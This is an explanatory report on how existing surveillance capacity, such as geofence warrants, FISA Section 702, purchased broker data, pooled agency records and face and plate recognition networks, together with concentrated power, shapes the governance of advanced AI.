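# How existing surveillance and concentrated power shape the governance of advanced AI

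## Surveillance capacity, concentrated power and AI governance defined

Surveillance means systematically monitoring people's personal details to influence, manage, protect or direct them. Governments use it to solve crimes, guard borders and detect fraud, while companies use it mostly to sell things. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to both because it can do work that once needed a person, such as reading a message or noticing that two records concern the same man. Advanced AI in turn needs more data and computing hardware than most organisations have, and several of the few that have enough acquired them by keeping records on the public.

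A language model is an AI model that reads and writes text, and can extract facts or draw inferences from it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Training and running them requires compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them.

### Surveillance capacity

Surveillance capacity is the legal powers, data, equipment and staff that let an organisation watch many people. A police force with ten thousand cameras but nobody to review the footage has less capacity than its equipment alone would imply. Gandy (1989) described surveillance technology as an integrated system, with devices for sensing, measuring and storing. Such a system has five stages: collection, storage, linking, analysis and action.

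One phone's location record went through all five after a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the facts in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Google collected the data through its Location History service, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes using GPS, Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and phone masts. The service was accurate to about 20 metres and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Over 500 million people had switched it on. Android users saw a warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and once on, it ran even when they were not using the phone.

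Google stored all of this in one central repository. Storage gets little attention, but the rest of the case depended on it. On the day of the robbery the police had never heard of Okello Chatrie, and they could look back at his movements only because Google had kept them. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone inside a boundary on the map. Google first produced records, without names, for phones within 150 metres of the credit union in the half-hour before and after the robbery. In the analysis that followed, officers narrowed the list and received two hours of movements for the remaining phones. One of these had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards. Linking means joining a record to other records or to a person. In this case it came after the analysis, when Google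 supplied identifying details for three users. Attaching a name to supposedly anonymous data is called re-identification. The action was a federal charge of robbery, to which Chatrie eventually pleaded guilty.

No single organisation did all this. The police could arrest people but relied on Google for the data. Google collected records on hundreds of millions of people without suspecting any of them, which makes Location History a commercial case of bulk collection. Once the database existed, police found it useful and their requests grew quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020.

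Officials have clear reasons to want such capacity. A geofence warrant can give investigators a lead when they have no suspect, although the Court noted some uncertainty about how often the technique works. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington State, reported that government data collection can also yield valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, but that critics worry about privacy.

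Chatrie's record was metadata, which shows who, when and where, and included no content, meaning the words or images that people exchange. Metadata can still be sensitive. A list of times and places can reveal a visit to a doctor, a lover or a party headquarters, and a computer can sort it easily. Lawyers for the US government relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule that people who hand information to a company lose their claim to keep it private from the state. Courts had applied the doctrine to telephone numbers and bank records, but the Supreme Court refused to extend it to Location History. It held that police carry out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches and seizures, when they obtain such data. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), from the UNC School of Government, recounts that Justice Samuel Alito dissented on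 the grounds that the data covered a short time around a public place and that Chatrie had opted in. His description is reasonable for what police learned about Chatrie, but weaker for the database as a whole, because police could have picked any two hours of his life from it.

### Concentrated power

Power is concentrated when so few people control a decisive resource or office that others cannot easily refuse, replace or correct them. In a state, they usually control an office, such as a ministry, a security service or the presidency. In a company, they control something others need and cannot readily get elsewhere. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, quotes panellists who worried about such concentration because a small number of companies and countries control most of the compute, talent and datasets that frontier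 AI requires.

*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of power. Instrumental power works through direct pressure, such as lobbying or policing. Structural power comes from holding a position that others must work around. Discursive power is the ability to shape what people want or regard as normal. For example, Amazon's Ring doorbell camera may make constant watching of one's own street seem ordinary. A company can have a great deal of all three and still lack advantages that a state has. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, counts AI companies among the actors that could misuse AI to seize power. But he also observes, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what an AI autocracy would require is illegal for them.

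States may need technology companies. Srivastava and Bullock quote a French government commission that concluded in 2024 that weak control of AI leaves a country in one-way dependence on others. They expect states and technology companies to cooperate and quarrel at the same time, rather than companies replacing states. Most of what has happened since broadly fits that expectation.

### AI governance

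AI governance is the set of laws, contracts, standards and institutions that determine how people build and use AI. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, is one of a group of transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Contracts bind only the parties and can be stricter or looser than the law. According to Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of War excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted them to allow "any lawful use".

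Developers often put standards into effect as technical safeguards built into the product. Anthropic, for example, runs a classifier, a second program that checks a model's output and blocks material that would help someone make a biological weapon. The classifier accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and Amodei complains that competitors are not required to pay for one. Institutions are the bodies that make, check or enforce the other three. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes one modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a dangerous model. He gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as another example. Both sorts of institution depend on good information, but the ITU report describes the technical ability to monitor what AI can do as severely limited.

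### How older infrastructure could shape the rules

Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's unease at the amount of power gathering in his industry "almost overnight, almost by accident". Others think it was much less accidental. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Sarah Myers West traces the AI boom to the surveillance business model and to the cloud infrastructure that a handful of firms already owned. West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Her thesis about where AI came from is a strong one, and it is easier to test the narrower claim that infrastructure predating advanced AI affects who can govern AI, and how. That infrastructure could do so in four ways.

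Data is the plainest link between existing surveillance and AI. An AI system does not need new sensors if it can draw on old records, and records that people gave up for one purpose may be used for another. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries. One of them is Sfera, which Moscow introduced to let metro passengers pay with their faces, and which also draws on passport and local-government databases. By 2022, according to reports the paper cites, police had used Sfera to detain 141 residents over protests.

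Existing surveillance also shapes AI governance through legal definitions. In the United States, whether police need a warrant depends on whether what they do is a "search", a term judges defined long before smartphones. Ten years passed between Google's first geofence warrant and the ruling in *Chatrie*, and during that time the judges of one federal appeals court split evenly on whether a search had occurred. A contract or statute that permits AI for any "lawful" surveillance adopts these definitions, including their gaps. One gap lets agencies buy personal data from data brokers, companies that collect and sell it, when they would otherwise need a warrant to demand it.

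Control of infrastructure also determines who can refuse whose demands. In July 2025 Google moved Location History off its servers and onto users' devices, and it now tells courts that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. One company's engineering decision thus closed off a technique that police had used thousands of times a year, before the Supreme Court had ruled on it. People who care about privacy may well welcome the decision, but it was still an exercise of concentrated power, and a company in that position could equally make the opposite choice.

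Finally, enforcing any rule about AI requires monitoring what users and models do, and the tools readily available for this are the ones already used to watch people: activity logs, identity checks and automatic scanning of messages. Safeguards that use these tools inherit their faults. For example, Flock Safety, an American company that sells licence-plate cameras, has police officers log a reason for every search of its data. Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found the entries too vague for auditors to learn much from them.

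### Path dependence

All four routes assume that old arrangements are hard to undo. Social scientists call this path dependence, and railways are a standard illustration. The most common track gauge in the world, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The economic historian Douglas Puffert explains that George Stephenson had worked with that gauge and kept using it. None of the original equipment is still in use, but the gauge has lasted because new wheels must fit old track, new track must fit old wheels, and each railway company wants to run trains over its neighbours' lines.

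Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, reserves the term "path dependence" for processes in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely, so that turning back becomes harder. He warns against using it to mean merely that history matters. His illustration is an urn with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. By the time the urn holds a hundred balls, one more draw shifts the proportion by less than a percentage point. The proportion eventually settles at a value that nobody could have predicted and that the first few draws largely determined.

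The process may also settle on a bad outcome. In a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, which Puffert reproduces, technique A pays its first user 10 and technique B pays 4. For every ten earlier adopters, A's payoff rises by 1 and B's by 3. After ninety adoptions, B would pay 31 and A only 19. But each newcomer compares the current payoffs and chooses A, so B never gets the adopters it needs to pay more.

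Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, objected that real people can see ahead. Whoever owned B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later, so somebody with a motive will usually correct a mistake that is worth correcting. Puffert replies that people lack this foresight when a technique is new. Pierson adds that politics is less able than the market to correct itself, because it has no prices to signal failure, politicians think short-term, and those in authority can change the rules in their own favour. Surveillance looks hard to correct on all these counts. A database becomes more useful with every other database that staff can search alongside it, and an agency that has come to rely on one will argue for keeping it. Advisers to the US government warned in a 1973 report, now in the archive of the privacy group EPIC, that the effects of computerised record-keeping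 "may acquire a self-reinforcing momentum".

Showing that an AI system uses old data is therefore weak evidence, because it shows only that history matters. Better evidence would be an agency that kept an intrusive system after a milder one became available, legislators who copied an old exemption into a new AI law, or a government that gave in to a supplier because it had no alternative. It would count against the claim if earlier choices were easy to reverse, if old definitions were promptly rewritten, or if newcomers achieved the same reach without inheriting any data.

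The six systems that Sania and colleagues studied give the claim some support. Four were still expanding, a fifth had reportedly fallen out of use, and officials had formally dismantled only one, an Amsterdam welfare fraud program called SlimmeCheck that failed a series of bias audits. But the researchers chose systems with a public record and looked for features that enable repression, leaving those that restrain it for later work, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often old infrastructure leads to harm. SlimmeCheck was also still a pilot, the stage at which a program is easiest to abandon. Google's change to how it stores Location History is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the feature was mature, popular and useful to the police. Even so, the change came nine years after the first geofence warrant, and many other apps still collect location data, including the Starbucks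 app, which the UNC School of Government gives as an example.

### The rival view

The capabilities of new AI models may matter more than the data that governments and companies already hold. Amodei argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer system, read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications, and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who never said so. It would also remove an old limit on tyranny, because rulers would no longer depend on people who might refuse their orders. If he is right, existing stores of personal records matter much less, because an actor with a good enough model could take whatever data it lacked. Google's transfer of location records to people's phones would protect those records only while the phones could resist attack. Amodei reports that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, has already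 upset the global balance in cybersecurity.

Sania and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. They conclude that authoritarian uses of AI do not depend on highly capable models, citing the Chinese policing platform in Xinjiang. Investigators found that the platform used simple rules to select people for detention. This is good evidence that weak AI combined with a large surveillance apparatus can do terrible harm, but it cannot show that strong AI would need the apparatus.

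The disagreement is over whether a model's ability replaces access to data, legal authority and compute, or multiplies the value of having them. For now, the evidence better fits the second view, and Amodei's own writing supports it more than his forecasts suggest. He says that the data-broker gap predates AI and that AI raises the stakes. The actors he fears most are those with the most access to AI, the most existing political power, or a history of repression. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, partly because it already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

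## How governments collect personal data in bulk

American agencies obtain personal data on large numbers of people in four main ways. They order technology companies to hand over foreigners' messages, intercept communications abroad, buy data on the open market, and get records from other agencies. These methods differ most in who has to agree beforehand. A secret court approves the rules for collecting foreigners' messages once a year, but an agency may be able to buy data with little more than the seller's agreement.

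### How Section 702 works

Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has let intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from US companies without a warrant for each person. Under the older parts of FISA, officials must persuade the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, that there is probable cause to think someone is a foreign power or its agent. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists 606 targets under that procedure in 2025 and 349,823 under Section 702.

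Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification that describes the kinds of intelligence they want, with rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' data and searching the data collected. The court then checks the certification and rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It has approved four topics: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. The court can reject a certification, as it did in February 2025 with the first one on drugs, because the rules did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version seven weeks later.

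An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) then chooses the targets. The court plays no part in this choice, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. The analyst must conclude that a person is not a US person (mainly a citizen or permanent resident), is probably outside the United States, and is likely to have or receive foreign intelligence. The analyst does not have to suspect the target of wrongdoing, so a foreign official or an engineer may qualify just by knowing something useful. The analyst records the reasons and enters a selector, such as an email address or phone number, for collection.

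The government then sends a directive to a communications company. Congress widened the category of companies that can receive one in 2024. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The messages go into government databases, and the NSA's published rules generally let it keep unreviewed messages for five years after the certification expires. The FBI receives only material on targets relevant to its full national-security investigations. In 2025 those made up 3.02% of all targets, or about 10,600.

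The databases also hold messages from people who communicated with a target. Gathering one person's data while targeting someone else is called incidental collection. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits, gives the example of a targeted journalist whose messages from American friends, relatives and colleagues are all collected. ODNI does not publish a count of the Americans this affects. The NSA usually masks their names in its reports, but other agencies can ask for them. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers and critical infrastructure.

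The last step is the query, a search of data already collected. An analyst can search for an American's name or email address without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. ODNI's counts for the last three years follow, with the FBI's years running from December to November.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
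| FBI search terms for US persons | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA, CIA and counterterrorism centre search terms for US persons | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches of metadata alone for US persons | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The number of targets rose by a fifth in a year. The search figures are harder to interpret because the middle two rows count distinct search terms, while the last row counts every search. In a count of distinct terms, one American with ten phone numbers and addresses could account for ten, but an analyst who searches the same address a hundred times adds only one. The FBI also sometimes runs searches in batches, and if one term in a batch of fifty concerns an American, the FBI counts all fifty. The figures are therefore useful for following a trend, but not for estimating how many Americans the agencies look up.

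Officials and critics disagree about whether Section 702 is bulk collection. ODNI says the law does not permit bulk collection, but Ball (2026), in *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance*, uses the term. ODNI is right about the targets, since an analyst chooses each one and nobody uses Section 702 to copy a whole country's email. But "bulk" is a fair description of how the programme collects data on the people who communicate with those targets, because there are a great many of them, no analyst chose them, and they are not suspected of anything.

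### What officials say the programme achieves

The government defends Section 702 largely by citing how often it uses the material collected under it. The U.S. Intelligence Community's fact sheet *Value of U.S. Person Queries* (2026) states that this material appeared in 63% of articles in the President's Daily Brief and 24% of NSA reports in 2025. That year, 90% of the operations against synthetic drugs that the CIA made possible relied on it "in some way".

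Percentages like these measure how often intelligence is used, which is a loose guide to its value. A briefing article may depend entirely on an intercepted message or take one minor detail from it, and another source might have supplied the same fact. Particular cases are better evidence. Savage and Barnes (2026) reported that the CIA had declassified the programme's role in uncovering the 2024 plot against Taylor Swift's concerts, in a case against a Mexican drug cartel, and in tracking chemicals shipped from China to make fentanyl. The CIA chose these examples during a lobbying campaign and presumably chose its best, but they still show that the programme sometimes produces very important intelligence.

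They mostly support collecting foreigners' messages, but Congress is mainly arguing about searching those messages for Americans. The official case for these searches is weaker. ODNI explains that a search can find the victim of a foreign hacker, or clear somebody who shares a terrorist's name. The FBI used an estimated 786 terms in 2025 mainly to protect the person named, and 3,934 terms for people it was already investigating. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) also shows that the FBI's total has fallen by 94% since 2022, when it was 119,383. ODNI credits technical controls, new policies and greater caution. Officials have not publicly said that the FBI lost anything important as a result, though an example would help their argument. If it lost nothing important, most of the earlier searches were unnecessary.

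### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date so that it has to revisit the law every few years. The law expired on 12 June 2026, days after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. A three-year extension had looked possible until then, Michigan Public reported, but even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to vote for one while Pulte was Trump's choice.

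Collection continued despite the lapse in Section 702. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders and directives already in force remain so until they expire. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so they run into March 2027. Wyden (2026), an Oregon senator who has long led the campaign for reform, wrote to colleagues that the court's opinion of that date remained secret and described serious abuses. Companies are unlikely to be able to use the lapse to refuse to comply. Yahoo tried during a similar lapse in 2008, and according to the Brennan Center the court ordered it to comply.

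The agencies cannot obtain new certifications under a repealed law. Once the existing ones expire, officials will generally have to seek individual orders by showing probable cause. The court would have to handle several hundred times as many targets as it does now to cover all the current ones, and many of those would not meet the probable cause requirement anyway. Glenn Gerstell, the NSA's former chief lawyer, told NPR that the lapse in itself was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid.

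By 9 December 2026 Congress had not decided whether to restore Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in November the intelligence director, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay endangered lives at home and among troops abroad. Supporters hope to attach renewal to the annual defence bill or another large package before the new Congress sits in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who expects "a very different 702" if his colleagues wait. Reformers expect the same, so they want to wait. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports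 that Senator Ron Wyden has never felt so close to real reform, including a warrant requirement. *Incoming House Democrats Oppose Lame-Duck Extension of Spying Powers* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that 31 newly elected House Democrats have asked Congress to leave renewal out of any must-pass bill.

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Ball that a six-month renewal could allow about eighteen months of collection, because each certification runs for twelve months. The programme has now continued for about six months without a statute, which supports her point.

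### Interception abroad under Executive Order 12333

Section 702 applies when the government collects data inside the United States with American companies' help. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the NSA's work abroad. The order allows bulk collection overseas with no particular target, and no judge supervises this collection, as Just Security explains.

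An intelligence service copies traffic from an undersea cable, a satellite link or a partner agency's equipment, filters out part of it, and stores the rest for analysts to search. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013 described how the NSA and its British counterpart copied data from the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their data centres abroad. Google responded by encrypting its links. A company that stores its customers' mail in several countries also moves Americans' messages across such links, so the distinction between domestic and foreign collection protects Americans less than it did when most of their calls stayed within the country.

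Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, tells US intelligence agencies to prefer targeted collection and limits their use of bulk data to six purposes, including countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) emphasises that the order's safeguards cover people of every nationality, and that citizens of qualifying countries can seek a review of their complaints. The Fourth Amendment gives foreigners no protection as broad. But a president can revoke an executive order alone, and ODNI's annual statistics do not include the number of people whose data the NSA collects under Executive Order 12333.

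If Section 702 is not renewed, some surveillance may move to this route, which has weaker checks. Six days before the lapse, Cotton and Grassley, the Republican senators who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees, urged the administration to look for other ways to monitor the same targets and, if necessary, to draft a new executive order to fill the gap. It is uncertain how much surveillance could move, because an executive order cannot simply set aside FISA's rules for collection on American soil.

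### Buying what a court would have to order

The US government calls data it can buy on the open market "commercially available information". Phone location is the best-known kind, and much of it comes from advertising. For example, before a free phone game shows an advert, it sends a description of the phone to an advertising exchange. The description includes an advertising identifier, which stays the same across apps, and often the phone's location. The exchange passes this data to many potential advertisers, who bid for the space in a fraction of a second. Only one wins, but all of them receive the data, so a data broker can take part simply to collect it. Other brokers pay developers to build tracking code into their apps.

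The broker sorts the records by identifier, which turns millions of scattered points into a separate track for each phone. The tracks have no names on them, but a phone that spends its nights at one address and its working days at another is usually easy to re-identify. Staff at an agency that buys a subscription can draw a shape on a map, list the phones that were inside it, and follow any of them backwards or forwards in time. The police did something similar with Google's data in *Chatrie*, but they had to go to a judge first.

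Joseph Cox reported in the technology magazine Motherboard in November 2020 that the US military obtained app data in two ways. Special Operations Command, which directs the armed forces' commando units, had bought access to Locate X, a location-search tool sold by Babel Street. Separately, the broker X-Mode collected location data directly from apps and sold it to defence contractors, and through them to the military. One of these apps was Muslim Pro, which gives prayer times and the direction of Mecca and had more than 98 million downloads. Cox did not show that the command bought Muslim Pro's data, though later accounts often say it did. The command said it used Locate X for missions overseas and followed rules protecting Americans. Muslim Pro said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode.

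The app's users were spread across the world, and nobody has published the American share. If Americans accounted for only 1% of downloads, that would be 980,000, or 2.8 times the number of people and groups the government targeted under Section 702 in 2025. The comparison is rough because some people download an app twice, delete it within a day, or refuse it access to their location. But even a tenth of that number would be a large group of Americans, in effect sorted by religion, in a dataset that agencies could get without naming a target or asking a court.

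Agencies say they need no warrant to buy personal data because they compel nobody. The company owns the records and chooses to sell them, as it might to a retailer or an investment fund. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read the Supreme Court's decision in *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for such purchases. It added that its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the American part of its location data. Another argument for allowing these purchases is that a rule stopping only American agencies looks odd if China's intelligence services can buy the same data. The obvious objection to comparing agencies with private buyers is that the government can arrest people.

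In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had used 127 days of phone mast records to link a man to a series of robberies. The Supreme Court held that obtaining those records from the phone companies was a search, and so generally required a warrant. In June 2026, the Court voted 6–3 in *Chatrie* to extend that protection from phone companies to Google, and from days or months of movements to a couple of hours. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people do not give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid.

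Both cases were about compelled disclosure, and whether they also cover purchases may depend on the Court's wording. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the Court as saying that police intruded on a protected interest when they "demand[ed]" the data. Government lawyers will stress that word, since an agency that buys data does not demand it. The summary also describes the holding as covering data the police "acquired", however, and buying data is a way of acquiring it. The critics have the stronger argument in principle. If people can reasonably expect their movements to stay private, it is hard to see why they should lose that expectation when a broker offers the data for sale. But the Court has not said so, and people whose location data an agency has bought will seldom find out and be able to sue.

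Meanwhile, government agencies continue to seek commercial data about people. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants, has repeatedly bought phone location data. Scott, who directs surveillance work at EPIC, cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon, in its talks with Anthropic, wanted permission to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing.

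### Pooling the records of separate agencies

Governments also hold a lot of personal data that people were required to provide. Anyone who pays tax or claims a benefit must report their address, their income and often details about their whole household. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how US agencies share such records, though it has wide exceptions, and a stricter law covers tax returns. In practice, habit and incompatible computer systems also helped keep agencies' records separate.

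In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to remove "information silos". The stated aim was to find waste and fraud. This is a serious aim, because an office that cannot see death records may keep paying pensions to the dead. The government soon used the shared data for immigration enforcement too. Nazzaro (2026), in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, called the White House's effort to obtain personal data unprecedented.

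In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement on sharing tax records. ICE then asked the tax service for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the tax service matched and handed over roughly 47,000. A federal judge in Washington declined to block the agreement in May, but in November another judge halted the sharing, finding that the way the tax service had carried it out probably broke the tax-secrecy law. The health department also gave immigration officials records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A judge in California stopped them from using data from the states that had sued, then ruled in December 2025 that the department could share basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical information.

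In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the president's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a legal challenge continued. The Department of Homeland Security also connected its immigration-status database to Social Security data so that state officials could check the citizenship of many voters at once. It is much easier for a court to order an agency to stop sharing data than to make officials disregard what they have already learned from it.

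### The British comparison

In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 regulates the intelligence services' use of "bulk personal datasets". These are sets of records about many individuals, most of whom are of no interest to the services and unlikely to become so. A travel database or an electoral roll could be one. To keep and examine such a dataset electronically, a service generally needs a warrant from a government minister, which a judicial commissioner must also approve. The requirement applies whether the service bought the data, received it from another department or obtained it covertly. Under American law, the rules depend mainly on how an agency got the data, so an agency can sometimes buy data without meeting a requirement that would apply if it demanded the same data.

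The British warrant, however, covers a dataset or a whole class of datasets, and does not require suspicion of anyone listed in them. In 2024 Parliament loosened the system by extending the warrants from six months to twelve and creating a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, by the London campaign group Privacy International, finds that intelligence agencies appear to be using AI to gather and make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, almost entirely in secret. British law at least requires a minister and a judge to approve the holding of a sensitive dataset, even if the people listed in it never find out.

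## Cameras, face recognition and the companies built on government demand

The records described so far mostly come from something a person did, such as using a phone, sending a message or claiming a benefit. Cameras also record people who merely walk or drive past. This used to matter less because somebody had to watch the footage. Face recognition and number-plate readers now automate much of this work, and police forces are important customers for both.

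### How a camera network identifies someone

Face recognition software first finds a face in a frame of video, then straightens and crops the picture. A neural network, a kind of program that learns from examples, converts the picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a template. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the length of a nose. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. Training requires an enormous number of faces, preferably each photographed from several angles.

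The system then compares the new template with those on a watchlist, which may hold wanted suspects, missing people or anyone else the operator has added. A common method treats each template as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Arrows that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. The operator chooses a match threshold, and the system sends an alert if the highest score on the watchlist exceeds it, usually with the two pictures side by side. An officer then decides whether the pictures show the same person and whether to stop that person.

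Police can also use the technology without a watchlist. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) distinguishes matching a face to a database of known individuals from tracking, which matches a face across several video feeds. Police can track a person without knowing their name and add it later. In a third use, an officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect and gets back a ranked list of similar faces, which will have a top match even when the culprit is not in the database.

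The officer's decision is the main protection against a false match. Thirteen British police forces use vans fitted with live face recognition. Sania and colleagues cite University of Essex auditors who found that operators had wide discretion to decide when its use was proportionate. Procedures also varied between deployments.

### Moving the threshold

Two photographs of the same person never produce identical templates, because light, angle and age all change how a face looks. Some true matches score lower than some lookalikes, so no threshold can separate the two groups perfectly. Suppose a hypothetical system gives scores from 0 to 100. Wanted people score 70 on average against their own photographs, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. Everybody else's best score against the watchlist averages 40, with a standard deviation of 8. If both sets of scores follow a bell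 curve, the results are as follows.

| Threshold | Wanted people missed, per 100 | Other people wrongly flagged, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 7 | 304 |
| 60 | 16 | 62 |
| 65 | 31 | 9 |
| 70 | 50 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 55 to 65 removes 97% of the false alerts, but the system misses more than four times as many wanted people. A better network moves the two curves apart and reduces both kinds of error, but somebody still has to choose a threshold by deciding which kind matters more. Police hunting a bomber might accept hundreds of false alerts, while the people stopped might not. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how rare wanted people are in the crowd.

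A longer watchlist causes more false matches at the same threshold. If a comparison between two strangers gives a false match with probability f, and the system makes N independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N. When f is one in a million, a passer-by has a 0.1% chance of a false match against a list of 1,000 people and a 9.5% chance against a list of 100,000. Real comparisons are not independent, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows why a threshold that works for a short list of suspects may be far too low for a national identity database.

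### China's camera programmes

China's Ministry of Public Security began building Skynet, a network of street cameras connected to police control rooms, in the mid-2000s. Sharp Eyes followed about ten years later and extended coverage to villages and small towns. Its planners wanted officials to be able to share footage from previously separate networks, and aimed to cover all important public places by 2020. Officials present the programmes as a way to prevent crime and find missing people.

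There is no reliable current count of the cameras. State television said in 2017 that Skynet had more than 20 million. Commercial estimates run to hundreds of millions, but these generally include cameras in shops and blocks of flats. Purchasing records give a firmer minimum. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that the average prefecture (an administrative area, usually a city and its surroundings) bought 2,118 surveillance cameras every three months. Across all the prefectures in the data, that comes to about 17 million cameras in roughly six years, counting only local purchases.

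Cameras are of limited use without software to search the footage. Beraja and colleagues counted 28,023 contracts between Chinese public security bodies and face-recognition companies from 2013 to 2019. These included contracts for Skynet and for a "Bright Transparency Project", which appears to be another translation of Sharp Eyes. Only 1,095 of the 7,837 companies in the industry won any, so the average winner had about 26. In August 2018 a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images, which is about the number of people in the whole province.

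Police data platforms combine camera matches with other records. National identity numbers make this easier, since the same number can appear in a travel record, a hotel register and a police file. Xinjiang's platform, the best documented of these, also draws on a database of second-hand cars.

### Plate readers and face searches in the United States

The American network grew out of thousands of local purchases. By mid-2025 Flock Safety had plate readers in more than 6,000 cities, according to Sania and colleagues. Each camera photographs passing vehicles, and software reads the plates and compares them with lists of stolen or wanted cars, including the FBI's national crime database. The system also records the time and location of cars that aren't on any list, and police can search those records later.

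Flock also sells to businesses and homeowners' associations. Customers own the data their cameras collect and can share it with police. Sania and colleagues report that informal sharing has given federal agencies a way around state laws on license plate data. A residents' committee that bought a camera to deter burglars may therefore be supplying data to a national search system, and its members receive no legal training for this.

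Plate readers also have matching rules, and a loose rule has much the same effect as a low threshold. Schneier (2026), in *Crypto-Gram*, a security newsletter, quotes a writer whom police stopped in Minnesota in a Range Rover from the manufacturer's press fleet. Somebody in Los Angeles had reported the theft of New Jersey plates numbered 34 03 DTM, and police entered them as 34 DTM, without the small digits in the middle. Flock's software also missed the small digits on the Range Rover's plate, 34 10 DTM, so it began alerting local officers whenever the car passed a camera. That week the network was tracking four other cars with similar plates in Minnesota alone.

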